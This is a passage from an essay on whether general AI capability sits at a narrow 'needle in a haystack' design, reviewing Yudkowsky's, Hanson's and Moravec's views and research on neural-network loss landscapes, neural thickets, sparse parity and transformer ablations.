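Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described intelligence as a system of many specialised parts that depend on each other, like the organs of a body. Removing a person's heart stops the body from working rather than just making it less efficient. He blamed AI's earlier failures on searching for a single essence of intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing, and on leaving out essential parts because researchers believed they didn't matter.

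He also thought the difficulties of the parts could multiply. A theory of concepts has to explain how a concept applies to what we perceive, how concepts combine (as when we picture a triangular light bulb) and how we form new ones from experience. Solving all three problems together seemed to him harder than solving them one at a time. For instance, if one idea in a hundred solved each problem, and the solutions were independent, only one combination in a million would solve all three, and the same kind of multiplication makes Needle hard.

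But Yudkowsky thought that the right set of parts, even in a primitive state, might work together as "a complete but imbecilic mind", which its developers could then improve. So he expected a missing part to prevent general capability, but crude parts only to reduce it. This is close to the missing gear, except that he expected many essential parts, some of them very complex. It conflicts with a strict needle, on which a crude version of the right design would do nothing.

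Yudkowsky came closer to saying that capability appears only near a correct design in *Artificial Addition*, a 2007 parable about a world where people add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Engineers build calculators by entering sums by hand for numbers up to one hundred, so a calculator asked for 200 + 200 returns an error. In 2002, Yudkowsky had calculated that a complete table of sums for 32-bit numbers would need about eighteen billion billion entries. The engineers and philosophers in the parable argue about meaning, common sense and how many decades the work will take, but nobody looks for the missing insight, which is how addition works.

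Without it, Yudkowsky writes, they lack the information to hit "a small target in a vast answer space". The parable is mainly about a single key insight that makes all of arithmetic possible, though the small target also suggests a needle in a haystack. His real example is reasoning about evidence. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but less so once we learn there was a small earthquake nearby. Researchers had patched together dozens of logics to handle such cases. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on graphical models, which represent how events influence each other's probabilities, then handled them in one mathematical framework.

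One of the clever ideas that fail in the parable is a machine that reads natural language and downloads millions of arithmetical statements from the internet. Developers now train language models largely on internet text, so later AI provides one of the most direct tests of the parable here.

Even addition isn't purely a needle-in-a-haystack problem, because a nearly correct adder is of some use. An adding machine that never carries is still correct whenever no column adds up to ten or more. If leading zeros are allowed, as in 07, that is true of about 30% of pairs of two-digit numbers and 0.25% of pairs of ten-digit numbers, so the machine becomes less useful as the sums get longer.

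Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated a critical threshold with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. He had also used this example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, during a 2008 debate with Hanson. A chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's team reached k = 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. Some of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without that delay the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

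For AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into very rapid growth, with perhaps only a narrow range between the two. That expectation is compatible with a smooth slope below the threshold. Each layer of uranium raised k, and Fermi calculated in advance that it would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. Yudkowsky worried that nobody understood AI well enough to make a similar calculation.

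He listed several ways for the growth to start. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough, or a collection of self-modifying programs might eventually take off. Someone might also apply an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale", which would require no new insight. He also described AI as making slow but steady progress on a scale from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards and mice to humans.

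Another of Yudkowsky's arguments counts against a needle. Natural selection produced human intelligence through random changes and without foresight, and he took this as an upper limit on how sophisticated a search for intelligence has to be. He cites an estimate that evolution went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms on the way. A blind search for one correct design among all combinations of just 200 binary choices would need about 10⁶⁰ tries.

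His clearest needle-in-a-haystack example is about an AI's values, not its ability. In a footnote, he writes that dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to him. He meant that an AI with almost the right goals might be no better for people than one with quite different goals. Someone could accept this and still think that an AI with a nearly correct design would be almost as capable.

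Yudkowsky claimed that there was a critical threshold, and he argued in *Artificial Addition* that a basic insight was missing. His 2002 account of interdependent parts resembles the missing-gear example. None of the three texts claims that the design landscape for general capability is strictly a needle in a haystack.

It is much less clear how large Yudkowsky expected the final step to be. The page *Missing gear for intelligence* on Issa Rice's wiki collects passages that suggest different answers. In one, he remarks that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. In others, he writes that architecture is mostly about deep insights, and refers to the secrets of computational neuroscience as taking a long time to develop.

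Rice also cites a 2013 scenario by Yudkowsky in which a seven-day lead lets one project overtake all the others for good, and takes this to suggest that the last step needn't be a huge breakthrough. The passage doesn't settle the question, because the leading project crosses the threshold through "a basic algorithmic improvement" that it has kept from its rivals, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how large that improvement is. If the last step is small, several projects may have nearly complete systems shortly before one of them succeeds, but if it is a large insight, all of them may look far from success to outside observers until someone has it.

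### Many small improvements, or more computing power

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the debate the two had about these questions on their shared blog in 2008. Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, who realised by 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

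Hanson doubted that seeing modern software on a trip to the future would have helped Engelbart's team much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far a project's gains build on each other and how quickly its output feeds back into its own work. He said this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. One computer laboratory is weak evidence about minds, but it shows that people can have the right ideas early and still lack most of what they need.

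In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than all the others, because a city works well by getting many details right. Its parts also depend on each other so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign them all at once. He thought the same was true of minds and concluded that they improve best gradually.

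Goertzel, Wigmore and, in 2002, Yudkowsky shared Hanson's premise that the parts of a mind depend on each other, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion because they assumed a different starting point. They pictured developers assembling a mind from parts, who may have nothing that works until most of the parts are in place, whereas Hanson's city already works and its people change it a little at a time. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a weak but working general system exists for developers to start from, and how much they would have to get right to build one.

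After a live debate in 2011, Hanson defined the dispute as a question of how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Yudkowsky expected large ones, partly because of the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson answered that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that older AI researchers usually saw new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. He also said that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He expected superintelligent systems to get their breadth mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources, and only a little from their architecture. According to AI Impacts, he later said the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

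The roboticist Hans Moravec put even more weight on computing power. He thought AI programs had been weak largely because they ran on weak computers. In 1998 he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the processing in a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s.

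Yudkowsky had mocked this kind of explanation in an early version of his parable, in which hopeful futurists blame the failure of artificial addition on inadequate computing power. A faster computer would do little to help the engineers with their table of sums. But the joke assumes that more computing power also couldn't fix the methods AI researchers had in 2002, and Moravec disputed that.

### What they would have predicted

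These writers rarely said what would prove them wrong, but most of their positions imply something about partly correct systems:

| | A partly correct system | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky | small adjustments usually change nothing | occasional large changes |
| Lenat | is useful but learns slowly | learns for itself once it knows enough |
| Goertzel and Wigmore | loses to simpler programs on every task | becomes far more able with the last few components |
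| Loosemore | stops responding to tuning | a distant design that may be impossible to find |
| Yudkowsky in 2002 | fails if a vital part is missing, works badly if all the parts are crude | developers improve the crude version |
| *Artificial Addition* | handles only what people have put into it | becomes general once someone has the insight |
| Yudkowsky in 2013 | improves slowly, with outside help | very rapid growth above the threshold |
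| Hanson | is useful in proportion to its tools and knowledge | many more small gains |
| Moravec | is as able as its hardware allows | improves as computers do |

Goertzel came closest to proposing a test. In a comment under the 2011 post, he suggested giving AI systems a wide variety of new, unannounced tasks, so that nobody could program a system specially for them. He predicted that most AGI programs would perform very poorly until they reached a "critical level of internal completeness", then make a large jump, followed by steady progress.

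A series of systems that did many unfamiliar tasks, badly at first and then gradually better, would count against that prediction. It would also count against *Artificial Addition*, unless someone had found the key insight along the way. Hanson and Moravec would have expected something like this, and Yudkowsky allowed for it in 2002. It would be little evidence for or against a critical threshold, because the neutron count in Fermi's reactor also rose and levelled off several times before the last adjustment made it climb without levelling off.

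## Is the space of network weights a haystack?

A large language model has billions of weights, so training it means searching a space with billions of dimensions. The search method is gradient descent, which is hill climbing turned upside down. Each step changes every weight by the same rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. Where the landscape is flat, every slope is zero and the weights don't change.

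Many researchers therefore expected gradient descent to get stuck in a local minimum, the upside-down version of a peak, which can be much higher than the lowest point in the landscape. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes a common belief that the main obstacle to training was the large number of bad local minima. Minsky had worried more about flat regions of the landscape.

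### Saddle points

A saddle point is a level point from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, like the middle of a mountain pass. When there are many directions, a level point is much more likely to be a saddle than a minimum. Dauphin and colleagues added that in the random landscapes physicists study, level points with a high error almost always have many directions in which the error falls. Level points with no way down are common only when the error is close to the lowest possible, so a typical local minimum in these landscapes is nearly as good as the best one.

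Real error landscapes are not random, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks that classified shrunken images. They located level points and counted the directions that led down from each. As predicted, points with higher error had more downward directions.

Saddle points can still slow training, because the error surface around them is often nearly flat. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a downward curvature of 1, the distance from the saddle grows by 10% at each step and increases a thousandfold in 73 steps. If the curvature is 0.01, the distance grows by 0.1% at each step, and the same increase takes about 6,900 steps. Someone watching the error during that time could easily conclude that training had reached a local minimum.

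### Connected solutions

Good solutions might still be isolated from one another. In 2018, two teams tested this by training the same network several times from different random starting weights and looking for paths between the resulting solutions.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured error along paths between the weights of two trained copies of VGG-16, an image classifier. Halfway along a straight path, the network got up to 90% of test images wrong, which is no better than guessing among the test's ten categories. The team then gave the path one bend and trained the bend's position to reduce the average error along the path. The error was then almost constant from one end to the other.

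The networks along such a route differ. When Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as two separately trained networks.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar routes independently. They placed a chain of points between two solutions and let it settle into low ground like an elastic band. They concluded that good solutions probably form one connected region instead of lying at the bottoms of separate valleys. They also cite earlier work in which high barriers separated the solutions of a network with three hidden units, but disappeared when the researchers added more units. This fits the idea of a holey landscape.

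Both teams studied image classifiers and started from solutions that training had already found. Their results are evidence that good solutions aren't isolated, but they don't show how much of the space good solutions occupy.

Neighbouring networks can also behave differently even when their average error is similar. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a language model's weights by a tiny amount (10⁻⁵) at a sensitive moment in training, then trained the changed and unchanged copies for another 200 steps. The copies' average error stayed close, but they differed on 35.7% of their top predictions for the next piece of text and on 16.2% of benchmark answers.

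### Neural thickets

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common good solutions are around a trained network. They studied language models after pretraining, the main training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. They defined solution density as the probability that a random change to the weights improves the model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

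δ(m) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

Here θ is the full list of weights and ε is a list of random changes, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001.

They applied this to Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. For each size, they made 500 randomly changed copies and counted how many scored at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share of copies that gained at least five percentage points also rose with size.

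A share of about 60% is less surprising than it sounds, because about half of all very small random steps on any smooth slope lead upwards. A pretrained model is probably on a slope for most individual tasks, since pretraining reduces its average error over all kinds of text rather than its error on any one task. It is more surprising that the larger models still worked after changes large enough to alter their scores by several points. In the smallest model, all 500 changes made GSM8K performance worse.

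The improved copies were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 changes by their effect on each of seven tasks, including programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They then calculated

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings for different tasks

A discordance of 0 would mean that the same changes were best for every task, and a value near 1 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. Discordance rose with model size, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. Gan and Isola use the term "thicket" for this kind of neighbourhood, which is dense with different specialists.

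They used the thicket to improve models by guessing. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 randomly changed copies, tests each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and lets them vote on every answer. They compared it with three standard methods of post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. Evolution strategies also begin with random changes but, as *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains, combine all the scores to estimate which way to step. All four methods used the same amount of training computation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in four cases:

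| Task and model | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Competition maths, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| Chemistry, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| Programming, OLMo3-7B | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |

RandOpt matched or beat the other methods in most of the cases Gan and Isola tried, but the comparison favours it because it used 50 votes per question and the others gave one answer. When the other methods also used 50 votes on Countdown, all three reached about 79%. A single copy chosen by RandOpt did much worse than the group of 50, though Gan and Isola trained one model to imitate the group and kept most of the gain.

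Some of the improvement was also superficial. A strict marker rejects a correct number in the wrong format, so Gan and Isola separated formatting fixes from corrected numbers on GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RandOpt answered 86.7% of the questions correctly, including 19.0% where the original model had found the right number but formatted it wrongly and 12.3% where it had got the number wrong. About three-fifths of the newly accepted answers were therefore formatting fixes.

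### Untrained networks

An untrained network has no thicket around it. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to networks with random weights, performance stayed near zero at every size. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion weights.

They reproduced the difference with a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. Without pretraining, no copy with randomly changed weights continued a straight line well. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some of the changed copies did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, and random changes did not improve it.

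Gan and Isola say that untrained networks are in a "needle in a haystack" regime, meaning that good solutions nearby are too rare to find by guessing. This is a weaker condition than being in a needle landscape, which also has no slope. Gradient descent starts from random weights and still reaches a working network, so the landscape around an untrained network must slope. The space of weights is therefore more like the warmer-or-colder game than the combination lock. Once pretraining has brought the network into a thicket, where good solutions are common, even blind guessing can improve it.

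### What the random changes do

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights, so the gains don't necessarily show that large models are surrounded by copies with new skills. A language model writes by scoring every possible next piece of text and, in its simplest mode, choosing the one with the highest score. The team made many variants of a model, each with a fixed random bonus or penalty added to each piece's score, then kept the best variants and let them vote.

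On a set of competition maths problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct got 63.3% by itself. With 1,000 candidates, random weight changes raised this to 74.7% and random score changes raised it to 81.3%. Voting among ordinary varied answers from the unchanged model gave 77.7%. With 5,000 candidates each, changing weights and changing scores did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was significantly better in three of the other six.

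Dufour and colleagues conclude that RandOpt's gains come from producing varied answers, selecting good variants and voting. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the surrounding weights hold special expertise. But Gan and Isola measured solution density on single copies, without voting. Dufour and colleagues also accept that useful structure may still exist near the trained weights, particularly in models with more than 7 billion weights, the largest size in their language tests.

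One of their measurements also supports the view that the landscape is smooth. They predicted the effect of a weight change by assuming that the model's scores change linearly with its weights. At the size of change used in their experiments, this correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which the model switched to a different piece of text. For changes six times as large, it predicted only 25.3%, so the approximation is good only near the trained weights.

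The choice of neighbours matters here too. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) adjusts the random changes to suit different parts of the network. On GSM8K, 25 adjusted changes gave better results than 300 ordinary ones.

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers an explanation for thickets. Gröger and colleagues adapted models to new tasks by adding a fixed list of numbers to the internal signals at each layer, the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this shift raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a widely used method that can respond differently to each input, reached 74.5%. Since the shift is identical for every question, only the unchanged model can distinguish one question from another. Gröger and colleagues infer that the model already has the ability and needs only a shift to use it. On this explanation, a random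 change to the weights produces a specialist when it happens to cause roughly the right shift.

If so, specialists should be common where many different pushes work. Gröger and colleagues made 300 random changes to the weights at each of several magnitudes, then retested the 20 best copies on new questions. They counted a copy as a specialist only if it gained at least ten percentage points. On GSM8K they found specialists in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the retested copies qualified. The share was 87% for a model with 3 billion weights and 12% for one with 27 billion, so size alone doesn't determine how dense a thicket is. A strong model also has less room to gain ten points.

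They repeated the search for nine behaviours, such as using bullet points, answering in French and writing like a pirate. For each behaviour, they measured how far they could change the strength and direction of a successful push before it lost half its effect. The search found specialists in none of the quarter of cases with the least room for error and in 17% of the quarter with the most. It found none for French or pirate speech in any model. Thickets are therefore patchy, and a model can have an ability that random changes to its weights almost never bring out.

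### A problem that is a needle

Some problems are needle-in-a-haystack searches. One is sparse parity, in which each example is a string of n random bits and the correct answer is whether the number of ones in a fixed set of k positions is odd or even. The learner sees the strings and the answers but not which positions matter.

A nearly correct guess about the positions predicts the answer no better than chance. If the hidden positions are 3, 8 and 15, a learner who knows only 3 and 8 will be right half the time, because the bit at position 15 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 1 reverses the answer. Every other wrong set also scores 50%, because the bits in the positions where it differs from the hidden set contain an odd number of ones exactly half the time. Only the hidden set does better, and it scores 100%. With 100 bits and ten hidden positions, there are about 17 trillion sets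 to choose from.

Theorists have proved that any method that learns only from averages over many examples, as gradient descent essentially does, needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as nᵏ, where n is the number of bits and k is the number of hidden positions. With 100 bits, each extra hidden position multiplies nᵏ by about 100.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which ordinary networks learned sparse parities by gradient descent, in close to the minimum time that this limit allows. The error stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network was gradually giving more weight to the hidden positions. Unlike a guessed set of positions, weights can change by tiny amounts, and the slope towards the right ones is extremely small but not zero. Gradient descent can follow it when k is small, but the training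 time soon becomes impractical as k grows. A network can therefore be learning while its error curve is flat, which is relevant to sudden gains on benchmarks.

As with Altenberg's landscape, the difficulty of sparse parity depends on the search method. If none of the answers is wrong, the problem is easy to solve with school algebra. Each example gives one equation about which positions matter, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for all 100 positions.

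Pretrained language models also have trouble with problems of this kind. Gröger and colleagues gave four models lists of invented words and asked for the remainder when the total number of letters, or of vowels, is divided by three. One miscounted letter makes the answer wrong. With a fixed push, accuracy was between 31% and 40%, where guessing gives 33%. A large version of LoRA did better on the vowel task, but reached only 52% and 55% in the two models they report. When the models had to count words instead, accuracy with the push was between 70% and 100%. Their internal signals already contained information about the number of words, so the push only had to use it.

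### What natural data provides

Networks learn language and images much more easily than sparse parity because in natural data, knowing part of a pattern usually helps. A small change to the parity problem has the same effect. Suppose three positions are hidden, and each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time. The table shows how often a learner can be right:

| Hidden positions known | Fair bits | Bits that are 1 a quarter of the time |
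|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 56% |
| One | 50% | 62.5% |
| Two | 50% | 75% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Both columns use the same rule, but uneven data gives the needle-in-a-haystack landscape a slope toward the solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* discusses theoretical work in which favourable, uneven data makes parities learnable. The slope gets shallower as the hidden set grows. With ten hidden positions, a single relevant bit shifts the chance of an odd answer by only 0.2 percentage points.

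In natural language, some words and word sequences are much more common than others. A model that has learned only word frequencies predicts text better than chance, and it improves again when it learns which words tend to follow which, long before it can follow an argument. The data is also redundant. Removing a word from a paragraph seldom reverses its meaning, and a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after one pixel is changed, whereas changing one relevant bit always reverses a parity.

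Abilities seem to build up in stages. Gröger and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. After the model had trained on 9 billion pieces of text, a fixed push already raised its accuracy at classifying text from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had trained on 105 billion pieces.

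Text often also includes intermediate steps, such as the working in a maths solution, and these would make parity much easier to learn. Suppose the examples for 100 bits and ten hidden positions also showed a running tally that started with the first two hidden positions and added one position at a time. A learner could then find all ten in at most 5,706 guesses instead of 17 trillion, by testing at most 4,950 pairs for the first two and fewer than 100 positions for each of the other eight.

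In Gan and Isola's experiment with curves, training on many shapes produced a neighbourhood of different specialists, while training on one shape did not. They suspect that varied data has the same effect in language models, but they don't establish exactly how pretraining creates thickets.

Natural data also contains some needles. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an almost correct key produces nonsense, and the internet has plenty of encrypted text. Being unable to decipher any of it raises a language model's average error only slightly, and the model can still learn to translate, write programs and answer science questions.

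## How much does the exact recipe matter?

Training finds good weights with the recipes people already use, but most early writers worried about finding the recipe. Goertzel and Wigmore, for instance, imagined a system with ten components that would be dramatically impaired without two of them. Researchers can test such claims by changing part of a working recipe, training a network with it and measuring how much ability is left. If the recipe is a needle, networks trained with altered versions should do no better than an untrained network.

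### Altering a transformer

A network's shape is one of the easiest things to change. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of the same size but different proportions. Leaving out the weights that encode the vocabulary, a transformer's size is roughly

weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

where the width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each piece of text. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had an error within 3% of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Doubling a network's size lowered its error by about 5%, so this change of shape mattered no more than a 1.5-fold change in size. Only networks with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions did much worse.

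In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) made more drastic changes. They trained about 50 variants of a transformer with 223 million weights, keeping the other training settings almost entirely fixed. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, required more weights or computation, or had been developed in the same code that the team used.

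One explanation the team considered was that the original transformer was "near-perfect". That wouldn't make it a needle, because improvements are also scarce near the top of a smooth slope. In OneMax, if 18 of 20 digits are right, only two of the 20 possible flips help. To distinguish a slope from a needle, we need to know how much the unsuccessful changes reduced performance.

The altered transformers lost fairly little performance. The unaltered transformer finished with an error of 1.84, and the variants ranged from 1.76 to 2.39. For comparison, a model that treated 30,000 possible pieces of text as equally likely would have an error of about 10.3. The worst variant had only 20 million weights, because its layers shared them. Another variant replaced attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant parts of the input, with a fixed way of blending nearby words. Its error was 1.99, and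 it scored 63.1 on a set of language tests, compared with 71.7 for the unaltered transformer.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test of 19 newer changes, nearly all of which had published claims of improvement. Their standard model had 1.2 billion weights and averaged 48.3% on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. They trained it three times to see how much the average varied by chance. Fifteen of the 19 changes moved the average by less than one percentage point. Only two improvements remained significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons, and the larger was 0.9 points.

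The worst result was closer to what a needle-in-a-haystack landscape would produce. In a standard transformer, the shares of attention given to the parts of the input must add up to 1, so a larger share for one part leaves less for the others. Sigmoid Attention scores each part separately. It raised the error by only 2.4%, but the test average fell to 32.2%, close to the roughly 30% that guessing would get on these mostly multiple-choice tests. Changing one formula therefore removed nearly all the ability that the tests could detect.

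Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the recipe for each change, so Sigmoid Attention might have worked with other settings. That would resemble an NK landscape, where the value of one part depends on the others. The result also shows that experiments that measure only error can miss a large loss of ability, because error may rise only slightly.

### A complete map of a small space

Altering a successful design reveals little about very different designs. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) defined a space small enough that they could train every design in it. It contains 423,000 image classifiers, each built by repeating a small block of up to five operations, chosen from three kinds and connected by up to nine links. The team trained each design three times at each of four training lengths. These roughly five million runs took more than 100 years of chip time.

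The classifiers had to sort small photographs into ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. After the longest training, most of the designs were more than 90% accurate, and the best reached 94.3%. Versions of two well-known designs that experts had made by hand reached about 93%. Replacing the most useful kind of operation with the least useful lowered accuracy by two percentage points on average.

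Ying and colleagues also took a random walk through the space, changing one operation or link at a time. Designs a few changes apart had similar accuracy, but beyond about six changes the autocorrelation was indistinguishable from noise. Fully describing a block takes 26 choices, so six is nearly a quarter of the total. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) compares several spaces of this kind and finds that NAS-Bench-101 has the lowest autocorrelation, so the others are smoother.

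A random description has only about one chance in 50,000 of giving the best design or one of the 11 that statistically tie with it. But 35% of all descriptions are within six changes of one of these designs, which is close enough to detect the slope. The space is therefore more like the warmer-or-colder game than the combination lock. Most searches that stop early still end with a good classifier.

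If most designs in a space are good, choosing at random should work well. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li, 2019) found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as a leading automated method on two standard tasks. Neither these tasks nor the photographs test general capability, so the comparisons between language models are more relevant.

### Different architectures at the same scale

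The main alternative to the transformer is the recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary. A transformer can look back at all the text it has been given, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that the two have complementary weaknesses. Transformers have trouble tracking something that changes step by step, while recurrent networks have trouble copying and recalling exact details.

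Merrill and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, with modern recurrent layers. They kept most of the recipe the same and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion pieces of text. It reached the same error as Olmo 3 with 35% less text, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, with 49% less. The replacement thus made training 1.5 to 2 times as efficient.

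The two models ended up with similar abilities. After pretraining, the hybrid was better at maths (27.0 against 23.3) and worse at programming (17.1 against 19.6). After a further stage of training, it was ahead in both maths (61.2 against 59.8) and programming (32.9 against 32.1).

*Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that hybrids with another low-compute substitute for attention consistently reached a lower error than pure transformers given the same amount of computation. The substitute alone did about as well as standard attention on most tasks but was worse at retrieving details from the text.

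*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares architectures under a different training objective. Its models, with about 3 billion weights, generate a block of text at a time by repeatedly refining a rough version. A transformer, a recurrent-style architecture called Mamba and a mixture of the two reached the same quality, although Mamba and the mixture had 11–13% more weights. On inputs of about 64,000 tokens, Mamba needed about a quarter of the transformer's computation.

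### Choices that can stop training

Other choices can make the difference between a working network and a useless one. The learning rate is the clearest example. Suppose that the error surface is a simple bowl with a curvature of 10. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − (10 × learning rate):

| Learning rate | Each step multiplies the distance by | Distance after 100 steps |
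|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 90% of the original |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.003% of the original |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.003% of the original |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | about 14,000 times the original |

Every learning rate between 0.01 and 0.19 works at least as well as those two, so the largest good rate is 19 times the smallest. But raising the rate from 0.19 to 0.21 makes each step overshoot the bottom by more than the last, and training fails completely.

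Initialisation, the choice of starting weights, matters most in networks with many layers. If each of 50 layers multiplies the signal by 0.8, the signal ends up about 70,000 times weaker; if each multiplies it by 1.2, about 9,000 times stronger. Either can make the network untrainable. With only three layers, the same factors leave the signal at about 0.5 or 1.7 times its original strength, which training can easily correct.

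A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to supply a change to the signal. If each of 50 layers multiplies the signal by 0.1, almost nothing gets through. With residual connections, each layer multiplies it by 1.1, and the signal grows about 117-fold, which is much easier to manage.

Getting one of these choices wrong can stop a deep network from working, but shallow networks tolerate poor starting weights and don't need residual connections. VGG-16, the image classifier that Garipov and colleagues used to look for paths between solutions, has no residual connections. Researchers could therefore build useful shallow networks before they had all of these choices right, and then work out how to add layers.

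Altering residual connections is also less harmful than removing them from a very deep network. Zhao and colleagues tried four alterations. None helped, and three significantly lowered the test average, by 0.9, 2.0 and 6.1 points. The worst altered model still scored 42.2%, well above guessing.

Some changes make training fail only in larger networks. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that significantly helped in the same study, moves some of the network's normalisation, which rescales signals to keep them in a manageable range. It worked in a model with 24 layers and 1.2 billion weights, but in one with 28 layers and 3 billion weights, training broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

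In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped the border between settings that work and settings that fail. The experiments used a tiny network with 272 weights and varied two settings at a time, usually the learning rates of its two layers. Each map had 4,096 × 4,096 points, so it took nearly 17 million training runs. Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. In all six versions of the experiment, new detail kept appearing across more than ten powers of ten in scale.

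The borders in Sohl-Dickstein's maps have fractal dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which finds similar borders in transformers. A smooth curve has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. Near borders like these, a tiny change in the learning rate can decide whether training works. This matters in practice because the best settings are usually close to the edge of instability, as Sohl-Dickstein notes.

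But a border can be intricate while the regions on either side are large, as a country with a ragged coast can have a wide interior. Sohl-Dickstein also chose by hand which parts of the border to examine, and points out that some parts are not fractal.

In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 networks with random settings on each of three tasks: predicting text, judging how two sentences are related, and classifying images. They varied five to eight settings at once, including the learning rate. Around the best settings, the error formed a simple bowl, with some random variation between runs. The bowl contained 44%, 57% and 34% of the settings in the three tasks, respectively. When they retrained some of the image classifiers 128 times each, only those with poor settings behaved irregularly.

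### How computing power changes the landscape

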